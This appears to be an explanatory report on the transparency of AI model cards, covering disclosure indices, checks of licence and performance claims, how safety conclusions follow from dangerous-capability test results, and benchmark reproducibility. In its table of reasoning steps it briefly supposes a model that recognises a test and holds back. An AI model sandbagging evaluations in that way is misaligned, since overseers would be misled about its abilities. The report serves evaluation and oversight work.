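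This pressure works mainly on companies willing to take part. In 2025 the researchers approached 23 companies and got seven reports, half as many as the year before. One company replied that its team was too busy. Five of the largest US developers, including Google and OpenAI, finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid ranking very low but see little benefit in ranking high. Public scores also miss some information. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that developers increasingly share information privately, and describes progress on public reporting as uneven.

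### What a score can hide

The index has also given points for empty statements. In its first two editions, a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, however incomplete. Wan and colleagues now say that some of the disclosures they rewarded were not useful, such as the statement that a language model is capable of "text generation". In the 2025 edition, the question is which capabilities the company specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

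Stricter questions improve the index but make its scores harder to compare across years. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe this fall as a decline in transparency, and some of it certainly is. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used in training in 2024 but no longer does. But 55 of the 100 questions were new in 2025, and only nine were unchanged. The list of companies also changed, and fewer of them prepared their own reports, a step that tends to raise a company's score. The averages alone can't show how much of the 17-point drop came from companies disclosing less.

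A company's score can depend heavily on which questions are asked. In studies published in the same month, xAI, which makes the Grok models, got 14 out of 100 from Wan and colleagues, the joint lowest result, and about 80 percent from Mamirov and colleagues, which put it among the leaders. Wan and colleagues assessed an older model, Grok 3, which may account for part of the difference. Their index also devotes a third of its questions to data, computing power and other resources, and it doesn't give credit for a topic merely because the company mentions it.

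Companies can also raise their scores by putting effort into the scoring process. After seeing their first results in 2025, companies clarified or updated their answers to an average of 19 questions and gained nearly ten points. Many of those changes presumably gave the public useful information. Mamirov and colleagues similarly offer a live dashboard that shows developers which items are lowering their scores. A team could use it to find a test it forgot to report, or only to find where an added sentence would earn points. Developers therefore have an incentive to pad their cards, though none of these studies documents one doing so to raise its score.

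### Checking whether cards are true

A few researchers have compared what cards state with something outside the card. The largest such check concerns licences. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 4,077 Hugging Face models labelled with one of three permissive licences, which let anyone reuse a model as long as they include the licence text and copyright notice. They scanned the files that would normally contain those documents and found the full licence text for only 4.2 percent of the models, and both the text and a copyright notice for 3.2 percent. Among applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, 74 percent had both.

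All 4,077 models would pass a completeness check, because the licence field is filled in. Most of the developers probably mean to allow reuse, so calling the labels false would be too harsh. But Jewitt and colleagues argue that without the licence text and notice, the user's legal permission is uncertain. A company that relies on the label could be using the model without a valid licence.

Kadasi and colleagues checked performance claims by running the 500 sentiment models themselves. Among the models whose cards gave a macro-F1 score, a measure that combines two kinds of error and counts each category of text equally, they report that about 88 percent of developers overstated performance. These overstatements weren't necessarily dishonest, since a score can fall when someone else runs the test with different data or settings. But random differences of that kind should produce about as many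 understatements as overstatements, so the figure suggests that developers tend to publish their most flattering result. Download counts correlated at most weakly with performance, so they were little help in identifying the better models.

Cards written by software need the same kind of check. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) used language models to check 48 machine-written cards against the files they cited, and only 26 passed in every section.

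Both of the larger checks were possible because outsiders could obtain the files or run the model. Outsiders can't check most claims in the system card of a closed commercial model this way. Even on Hugging Face, researchers can only check what a developer has chosen to state. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traces licences from datasets to the models trained on them, but only 7.1 percent of models on the site declare their training data in a form that allows this. The developers of those models may be more or less careful about licences than others. Leaving the field blank slightly lowers a model's completeness score, but it also leaves researchers no statement to test.

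## Linking safety conclusions to test results

Outsiders can check whether a developer's safety conclusions follow from its reported results, even without rerunning its tests. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) suggests asking exactly what the developer is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. The guide is mainly about exaggerated claims of ability, such as claims of advanced "reasoning" based on multiple-choice science questions. Safety conclusions can overgeneralize in the opposite direction, as when a developer tests a model on a few narrow tasks and concludes that it lacks some broad and dangerous ability.

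Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one. A model that solves a problem it hasn't seen before can evidently solve problems of that kind, but a model that fails may only have needed a better tool or a second attempt.

### From a score to a conclusion

Suppose a developer wants its card to say that a new coding model "does not pose a high risk" of helping inexperienced criminals break into company networks. The developer has to make seven decisions or observations to support that claim with a test score, and each can go wrong.

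| Step | In this example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A small group with no hacking experience breaks into a company's network | The developer names no attacker, so readers can't tell how much help would be dangerous |
| Ability | Carrying out a break-in with little human guidance | The attackers are really held back by something else, such as staying undetected |
| Test | 100 exercises on simulated company networks | The exercises are much easier or much narrower than real networks |
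| Elicitation | Suitable prompts and tools, and several attempts | The model fails for lack of a tool that any attacker would have |
| Threshold | Success on fewer than 20 percent of exercises | The developer chooses the number after seeing the score |
| Result | 14 successes | Luck, scoring errors, or a model that recognises the test and holds back |
| Inference | The model does not pose a high risk | The score shows only that the model is weaker than another one |

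A precise result doesn't correct a mistake further up the table. If real attackers need an ability that the exercises don't measure, running a thousand exercises instead of a hundred won't help.

The threshold needs the most explanation, because scores can support two different conclusions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, distinguishes thresholds that "rule out" a dangerous ability from thresholds that "rule in" one. In its invented example, a model takes a multiple-choice test on solving laboratory problems. Choosing the right answer is much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that scores below 60 percent, the level of a science undergraduate, almost certainly lacks expert ability. A score above 60 percent is only weak evidence that the model has expert ability, and the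 developer would have to test further.

An easy test helps rule out danger only while models fail it. Once they pass, the developer needs a harder test or another kind of evidence.

The developer also has to decide which score to compare with the threshold. In another of the standard's sample passages, a model averages 47.3 percent over its runs but scores 68.8 percent in its best one. If the threshold were 60 percent, the developer could rule out the ability based on the average but not on the best run. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report both scores where they can, since a single dangerous answer may be enough to do harm.

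### A 2025 review of three companies

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, compared the safety conclusions of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with their published test results. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) found that the companies usually reported the scores and the conclusion but didn't explain how the scores supported the conclusion.

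The clearest case of a safety conclusion left unexplained is in the biology section of OpenAI's report on its model o3. OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. Models that could give such help would have crossed the company's "high risk" threshold. OpenAI reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as nearly saturated, meaning it was almost too easy to distinguish between strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI did not explain why these results put the model just below the threshold, or what result would have changed that conclusion.

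OpenAI's conclusion may still have been right, because a model can answer written questions as well as an expert and still be of little use to a novice at a laboratory bench. But once o3 had passed the tests, they could no longer rule out that it would help a novice. OpenAI needed other evidence for its conclusion, which it did not identify in the report.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities because it did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The company mentioned open-ended testing by people trying to get dangerous help, but published results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic thought Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It published thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant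 or which tests the decision depended on. It also repeatedly noted that Sonnet was weaker than Opus, which doesn't show that Sonnet was safe.

Stein-Perlman found similar gaps in the companies' cybersecurity conclusions. OpenAI reasoned that its models solved too few professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, to be dangerous. Its Deep Research product had solved 70 percent of them, and OpenAI did not say what percentage would count as dangerous. Google DeepMind's scores were low enough to make its conclusion plausible, but it gave no threshold either.

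The review also describes how much elicitation can change a score. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 percent. Meta's model was not dangerous, but Meta had been wrong to treat the low score as proof of that. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 on a set of AI research tasks, while METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

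Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic survey. The examples show that poor elicitation can greatly change a result, but not how often it does.

None of the comments under the article is identified as coming from any of the companies. One reader defended very demanding thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require a long memory or continued learning, so models look more useful in tests than they are in practice. This is a reasonable argument for not panicking at an expert-level score, and the companies could have included this kind of explanation in their reports.

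### What the STREAM standard asks for

Two months later, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, which turns such complaints into a checklist. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups and covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report |
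|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat and ability that the test concerns, the scores that would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, how the marking scheme was made, and who or what did the marking |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts, tools and computing budget |
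| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, the uncertainty and number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores and how the people were recruited and tested, or the reason for having none and another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its basis, what would have refuted it, a forecast, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

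A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only the stated minimum, and zero otherwise. To meet the minimum for the criterion on refutation, a report must state what evidence would have significantly changed its conclusion. To get the full point, it must also state whether the developer registered its interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible outside body. McCaslin and colleagues borrow the idea of advance registration from the social sciences, where researchers record their plans beforehand so that they can't quietly adjust them to fit the results. A developer may still change its interpretation later if it discloses the change.

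The standard is designed to prevent the padding that ordinary completeness scores reward. It replaces vague questions, such as whether the report describes how the test was developed, with specific ones, such as whether someone independent reviewed the answer key, so a vague sentence earns little credit. Information also has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The developer can withhold sensitive details without losing points if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body confirms this in the report.

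STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test, so a developer could score well by fully describing a badly designed test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. A good score means only that an expert reader has enough information to spot a bad test.

### How three reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to every chemical and biological benchmark in the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. The count was 11 of 23 for the best-reported Claude Opus 4 test and 5 of 19 for the best-reported Gemini test.

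The companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met in at least one of the three reports, including eight that were fully met. For the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals and OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores, but no company reported both.

Missing details of this kind can change how a result looks. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores to Google DeepMind's chart, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison unduly favors Gemini on the virology test, because the experts had answered a harder version. OpenAI used the easier version of the same test, in which each question has a single right answer. Its new model, o3, and the older o1 both scored 59 percent, so a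 reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. When the test's makers later ran the harder version, in which the model must pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

No report met the remaining seven criteria, three of which readers need to check a conclusion: a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans. Reed and colleagues suggest printing one question with the sensitive parts blacked out, as OpenAI had done in earlier research.

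The companies had already partly addressed the third omission. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally but did not publish them in enough detail. Anthropic published thresholds for single tests but did not explain how the results would combine into a higher or lower level of risk. A fair argument against fixing such rules is that the science is young and a rigid formula might force a bad decision. Reed and colleagues therefore ask only for an indicative list of results that would raise the expected level of risk. The developer could revise this list openly as it learned more.

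All three graders had helped write the standard, and the companies had written their reports before it existed. But the graders sent their assessments to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalizing them. They also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so most other developers would probably have scored lower.

### Thresholds in the cards of late 2026

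Newer cards explain their conclusions better than the 2025 reports did, but the most important judgements still have no numerical threshold. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "benchmarks of notable capability" for its automated biology tests and compares the model's results with them.

| Test | Benchmark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
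| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Gene-synthesis screening | All criteria met for 10 of 10 targets | 1 of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Better than three quarters of 57 human participants | Exceeded |
| Predicting whether virus shells assemble | Better than a basic use of specialised software | Exceeded |

At least some of these benchmarks predate the model. For the RNA test, Anthropic now thinks two newer measures distinguish better between recent models, but it kept the old measures and benchmarks so that the results would be comparable with those in earlier cards. This is good practice, because a company that changes its measure and its threshold at the same time can reach almost any conclusion.

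However, exceeding a benchmark has no automatic consequence. The first three tests concern known weapons, for which Anthropic assumes that the model could help and applies safeguards. The last two concern new weapons, and a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for these if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the benchmarks on both of these tests, but Anthropic still concluded that it falls short of the threshold.

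Anthropic regards the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient, so passing them doesn't prove the larger ability. But because the tests no longer rule the ability out, the conclusion now depends on expert opinion. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model rarely has new ideas, goes along with weak plans, misreports some of the literature, and gives estimates that turn out to be guesses. The biologists' median rating of how much it helped was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of three chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. None of the experts gave it a 4, the score for a world-leading specialist.

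Three people disagreed so widely that the result could depend heavily on whom the company invites. Most of the experts also used an earlier version of the model without refusal training, which may have had worse judgement than the final one. Anthropic acknowledges this modestly lowers its confidence.

Even so, a reader can see which facts the conclusion depends on, which they could not do with o3. If a later model regularly came up with new ideas and rejected bad plans, Anthropic would need another argument. The card does not say how much better the model would have to be, or how many experts would have to give it a 4, before this argument failed.

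The next card, for Mythos 5.2, also did not say what test result would count as crossing the threshold. In a November exercise, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic could easily have set a threshold score in advance. Mowshowitz doubts that the present method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a version of its safety framework that puts less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of an earlier Mythos card. An overall assessment can include evidence that no single test captures, but it also makes each new result easier to explain away.

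Anthropic does use a number for research on AI itself. One of its reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below the threshold is that it sees no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that is due to AI. Many of the measurements behind this are secret, but a definite figure at least lets outsiders disagree precisely. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz disputes the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 was still below the threshold.

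OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-6 Astra is easier to follow, partly because OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion. Before the release, it set out two conditions, either of which would put a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) then announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and described the model's abilities in words close to the first condition.

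The condition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". This vagueness matters less when a developer decides that a model is dangerous, because a mistake would lead to unnecessary safeguards, not missing ones. But the argument for releasing Astra then depends on how well its safeguards work, so readers need the same chain of reasoning for them.

### Fourteen successes in a hundred

As an example of a numerical threshold, the developer of the coding model promised in its card to call the model safe only if it succeeded on fewer than 20 percent of tasks. The model then succeeded on 14 of 100.

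If the promise concerned only those 100 exercises, the developer has kept it. But the exercises matter because they stand in for the many real networks that criminals might attack, and a different hundred would have produced a somewhat different score. The Wilson interval is a standard way of calculating which underlying success rates are consistent with a result. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of tasks, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

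(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.14 and *n* = 100, this comes to 0.153 ± 0.068, or from about 8.5 to 22 percent. The interval extends past 20 percent, so the test does not establish the claim. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent would score 14 or lower about 8 percent of the time. The test doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, since most of the interval is below the threshold.

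The model would have had to succeed on 12 or fewer of 100 exercises for the whole interval to fall below 20 percent. A larger test would also have helped, since the same success rate on 200 exercises (28 successes) gives an interval of about 10 to 19.5 percent. But the developer should choose the number of exercises beforehand, because adding exercises until the interval drops below the threshold gives it extra chances to pass by luck.

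The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of exercises, and the number of attempts could matter far more. Suppose the model had one attempt at each exercise, with a 14 percent chance of success every time. With ten independent attempts at each, it would solve about 78 percent of them at least once. But if it always solves the same 14 exercises and never any others, extra attempts would leave the score at 14. Readers can't tell which is the case unless the developer reports the results of repeated attempts.

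### A model entry

A card can present all this in half a page. The last row of the entry below lists reasons the argument might fail, which engineers who write formal safety arguments call defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a fuller template, with spaces for the claim or evidence each defeater affects, its severity, what would trigger it, who reviewed it, how to monitor it and what risk remains.

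The details are invented, and the developer allowed ten attempts at each exercise.

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model does not give people without hacking experience substantial help in breaking into the network of a small company. |
| Threshold | The whole 95 percent Wilson interval for the success rate must be below 20 percent. In an earlier trial, novices using a model that scored 20 percent did no better than novices using a search engine. The developer set the threshold on 3 March, before testing, and sent it to an outside evaluator. |
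| Conditions | Release version 2.1, with refusal training removed and no filters. 100 exercises drawn at random from a set of 400. Standard security tools, internet access, and ten attempts of up to two hours each. One success in ten counts as solving the exercise. |
| Result | 14 of 100 solved. 95 percent interval: 8.5 to 22 percent. Staff read the records of all 86 failures and found none caused by faulty software. |
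| Inference | The test does not establish the claim. The developer will treat the model as high-risk, and keep the matching safeguards on, until it has run a separate test on the 300 unused exercises. |
| What would overturn it | Towards lower risk: an interval entirely below 20 percent in the second test. Towards higher risk: an interval entirely above 20 percent, an outside tester solving more than 20 of the original exercises with better tools, or a confirmed break-in by novices who relied on the model. The head of security testing checks for new evidence every month. |

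## Reporting test results so that others can check them

To check a result such as 14 successes in 100 exercises, an outsider has to run the same test on the same model. The benchmark's name and the score are not enough to repeat the test, because testers make many choices that affect the score and often leave them out of the card.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model has to repair faulty software. Suppose a developer and an outside evaluator both test the same model on it and report the results honestly. The results below are invented.

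| Detail | Developer | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Release of 4 May, high reasoning effort | The same |
| Subset | The 477 problems that ran properly on its machines | All 500 problems |
| Prompts and tools | Its own coding agent | A simple agent that it uses for every model |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, up to 64,000 tokens per reply | Temperature 1.0, up to 32,000 tokens per reply |
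| Attempts | One per problem | One per problem |
| Scoring rule | The repaired software passes the benchmark's checks | The same |
| Result | 334 solved, or 70.0 percent | 315 solved, or 63.0 percent |

The temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the token limit controls how much it can write before the software cuts it off.

Neither report is wrong. If the developer counted the 23 problems it skipped as failures, its score would fall to 66.8 percent, and the different agents and token limits could easily account for the remaining 3.8 points. But a reader who saw only the two percentages might think the developer had exaggerated.

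### How much the set-up matters

According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because it had trouble with its infrastructure. Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that changing only the scaffold altered GPT-5's result on the same benchmark by up to 11 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 percent.

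The memory and other computing resources available during a test also affect its results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment that ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for coding agents, under six limits on computing resources, with the same scaffold and tasks each time. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommended allowance. Up to about three times that allowance, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, they let the model use methods that would otherwise have failed, such as installing large software libraries, which made the test easier. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads smaller than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

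What an outsider tests depends on the host as well as the exact model version, because many companies may host the same open-weight model. Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, on several such models through different hosts. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and some capped answers at a shorter length than they advertised. One host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so OpenAI's gpt-oss model performed the same at all three levels.

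The wording of the prompt now matters less, at least on simple tests. Four common software packages word the GPQA-Diamond questions differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent. But scores from repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much, so the difference could have been chance. On other tests, a second language model marks the answers, and the card has to name that model because a different one could give a different score.

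Cards published in 2026 still make such comparisons difficult. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) set out to condense 22 model and system cards into something the size of a playing card. They found that even developers who report the same benchmark may use different subsets, scaffolds or levels of reasoning effort.

### Evaluation Cards

In *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues introduced an online tool that gathers published test results and shows what is missing from them. To decide what a good report should contain, they reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed people who run tests or use the results in policy work. The tool draws on existing sources, so developers don't have to fill in another form.

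*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared repository of test results. Each record covers one run of a test and includes who ran it, the model, the settings and the result. The repository accepts incomplete records and marks unknown settings as missing instead of assuming a default. It also stores conflicting results as valid records. For example, it includes scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's older LLaMA 65B model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The scores differ because testers used different software to run the test.

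The benchmark descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, which uses a language model to summarize each benchmark from its published paper and data, then checks the summary for factual errors. Two public catalogues supply model details, such as release dates. Developers can also state whether a model or benchmark is still maintained.

Evaluation Cards gives every score a five-level path. Reuel and colleagues use the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH".

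| Level | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of that test | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The full path shows that the claim is about one part of one test. This matters because the overall MATH-500 scores that three organisations reported for GPT-5 range from 84.7 to 98.9 percent.

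The tool attaches four warnings or descriptions, which Reuel and colleagues call signals, to the results.

| Signal | What it tells the reader | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether basic settings for repeating the test are available | Flags a result if the temperature or token limit is missing. Tests of agents also need the scaffold, the plan for the run and its limits. |
| Reporting completeness | How much documentation accompanies the benchmark | Averages 28 fields, with a fraction of a point for a partly filled field |
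| Provenance | Who reported the score, and which risks apply to the benchmark | Labels the source as the developer, an outsider or a collaboration, and copies risk labels from the benchmark's description |
| Comparability | Whether reported scores for the same model and metric disagree | Flags a gap of more than 5 percent of the metric's range, between set-ups or between reporting parties |

The tool shows specialists exactly which settings are missing or different. It gives other readers a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It does not assign grades or set a pass mark.

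### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. They grouped results that shared a model, benchmark path and metric, which gave 50,461 combinations. Of these, 48,698 (96.5 percent) lacked at least one field that the reproducibility signal requires. The token limit was missing from 95.6 percent and the temperature from 93.9 percent. Every test of an agent lacked both the plan and the limits for the run.

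This is a low standard, since a result could meet it without including the prompt, which an outsider would need to repeat the test. But a setting that is missing from the repository may be available elsewhere. Much of the data comes from public leaderboards, and a developer may have published the temperature on a page that nobody has added. Some hosts also don't let testers choose every setting. The 96.5 percent therefore shows how rarely the details accompany the score, but somewhat overstates how often they can't be found.

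The researchers also calculated a median completeness score of 10.7 percent for the 635 benchmarks, but only 211 of these had a matching description from Auto-BenchmarkCards. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93 percent and the rest scored 11 percent. The low median may mostly reflect how many benchmarks Auto-BenchmarkCards has yet to cover, rather than how well their makers documented them.

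Of the 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, 98.2 percent had results from only one party, usually someone other than the model's developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1 percent of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5 percent on general benchmarks and 0.8 percent on safety benchmarks. The safety figure understates how much the public has to trust developers, because the repository mainly covers public benchmarks, while developers base many of the safety conclusions in their system cards on private tests that nobody else can run.

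When several organisations reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, their scores often disagreed. Reuel and colleagues found 181 such groups of scores, and in 94 of them (51.9 percent) the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 5 percent of the metric's range, or more than 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They also report that at least one metric diverged in only 7.2 percent of all model-benchmark pairs with several reporting parties. The two rates have different denominators, presumably because the parties share no metric in many of those pairs.

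A divergence of this size doesn't always mean the testers disagree about the model. The tool uses the same 5 percent threshold for every benchmark and doesn't allow for chance variation, so it would flag the harmless range of 74 to 80 percent that Epoch AI found on GPQA-Diamond. It can also confuse benchmarks or models with similar names. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, the tool identified 98.3 percent of models correctly but only 77.4 percent of benchmarks. Their most striking example is the MMLU-Pro score for "Llama 3.2", which one organisation reported as 20.9 percent and another as 61.8 percent. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

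The 181 groups are also a tiny and unrepresentative part of the data, so nobody can tell from them how many of the other scores would change if someone else repeated the test.

Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence of a rigorous evaluation, although the score measures only documentation. They call this "safetywashing" and admit that they can't fully prevent it. The tool also doesn't yet have a separate field for recording whether a benchmark's questions have leaked into training data.

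### First-party and third-party scores

Developers have an obvious reason to choose a flattering set-up when they test their own models, and they report less about that set-up than third parties do. In 180 cases with both first-party (developer) and third-party results, third parties had supplied 16.6 percent of the basic reproducibility fields on average, and developers had supplied none.

Poorly documented scores can still be accurate. Epoch AI compared the published GPQA-Diamond scores of eight leading models, released between 2023 and 2025, with its own results and found no statistically significant differences. For GPT-5, the published score was 85.7 percent and Epoch AI's was 84.5 percent. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but that could easily happen by chance. The margins of error were wide enough to hide an exaggeration of about 4 points or more, and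 the comparison covers only one simple test that anyone can run. Still, it suggests that large developers seldom inflate such scores by much. Kadasi and colleagues, in contrast, found many overstated scores for small sentiment models on Hugging Face.

An outside evaluator who doesn't know a model well may not get its best performance. Testing models in a standard scaffold makes comparisons fairer, but testing a model in its developer's own product gives a better idea of what it can do. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that an outside auditor do both and publish both scores. This would cost more, but readers could see how much of the score came from the developer's software.

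### Results for each group

An average score over very different cases can hide a serious failure, even if the score is repeatable. OpenAI (2026) avoided this in its 16 November model card for an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. Platforms can already recognise copies of known images by their digital fingerprints. A classifier estimates whether a new image shows abuse, so it can help find children whose abuse nobody has yet reported.

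The headline result was OpenAI's estimate, from a test on images that users had uploaded, that its new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). Reviewers would have about half as many images to look at, but readers can't tell from this figure which children the classifier misses.

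OpenAI also broke down its results by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal detected about 61.3 percent of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 38.7 percent of those images, roughly 2.5 to 4 times the rates for the other groups.

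An average could easily have hidden this. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a tenth of the abusive images in a test set are tagged as Black and that the classifier detects 88 percent of the rest.

| Abusive images | Number | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged as Black (61.3% detected) | 1,000 | 613 | 387 |
| All others (88% detected) | 9,000 | 7,920 | 1,080 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,533 | 1,467 |

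The average is 0.1 × 61.3 + 0.9 × 88, or 85.3 percent. This is within the range of the real results for the other groups, so a reader who saw only the average would have no reason to suspect a problem. Images tagged as Black make up a tenth of the total but more than a quarter of those missed.

The average would also be a poor guide for the engineers. Increasing the detection rate for images tagged as Black from 61.3 to 88 percent would raise the average by only 2.7 points. A 3-point improvement on all the other images would raise it just as much, but would widen the gap.

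Results for groups also need to include the number of images. For a rate of 61.3 percent, the 95 percent Wilson interval would be roughly 47 to 74 percent with about 50 images, and 58 to 64 percent with 1,000. The choice of groups also matters. Rodriguez and colleagues note that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so if the classifier has trouble with darker skin or poor lighting, racial tags will show the cause only indirectly. Separate results for race and age can't show whether the classifier does especially badly on the youngest Black children, which is why the 2018 template calls for results on combinations of groups.

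### The mix of images in the test

A platform can use the detection rate to estimate how much abuse the classifier will find. To decide how many reviewers to hire, it also needs the classifier's precision, the share of flagged images that really show abuse. Precision depends heavily on how common abuse is among the images, so a figure from a test set can be badly misleading.

Suppose a classifier detects 85 percent of abusive images and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless ones. On a test set with 1,000 images of each kind, it would produce 850 correct flags and one false alarm, for a precision of 99.9 percent. On a real platform where only one image in 100,000 is abusive, the same classifier would raise about 100 false alarms per 100,000 uploads and find, on average, 0.85 abusive images. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

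OpenAI explains this difference in its card, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, which makes free safety software for online platforms. Early users of the classifier reported very different results. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, while invideo AI banned the user in one of every four flagged cases. These figures measure different things on different platforms, so a third company can't predict its own results from either. To do that, it would need the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how common such images are among its own uploads.

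### Candour and the fear of blame

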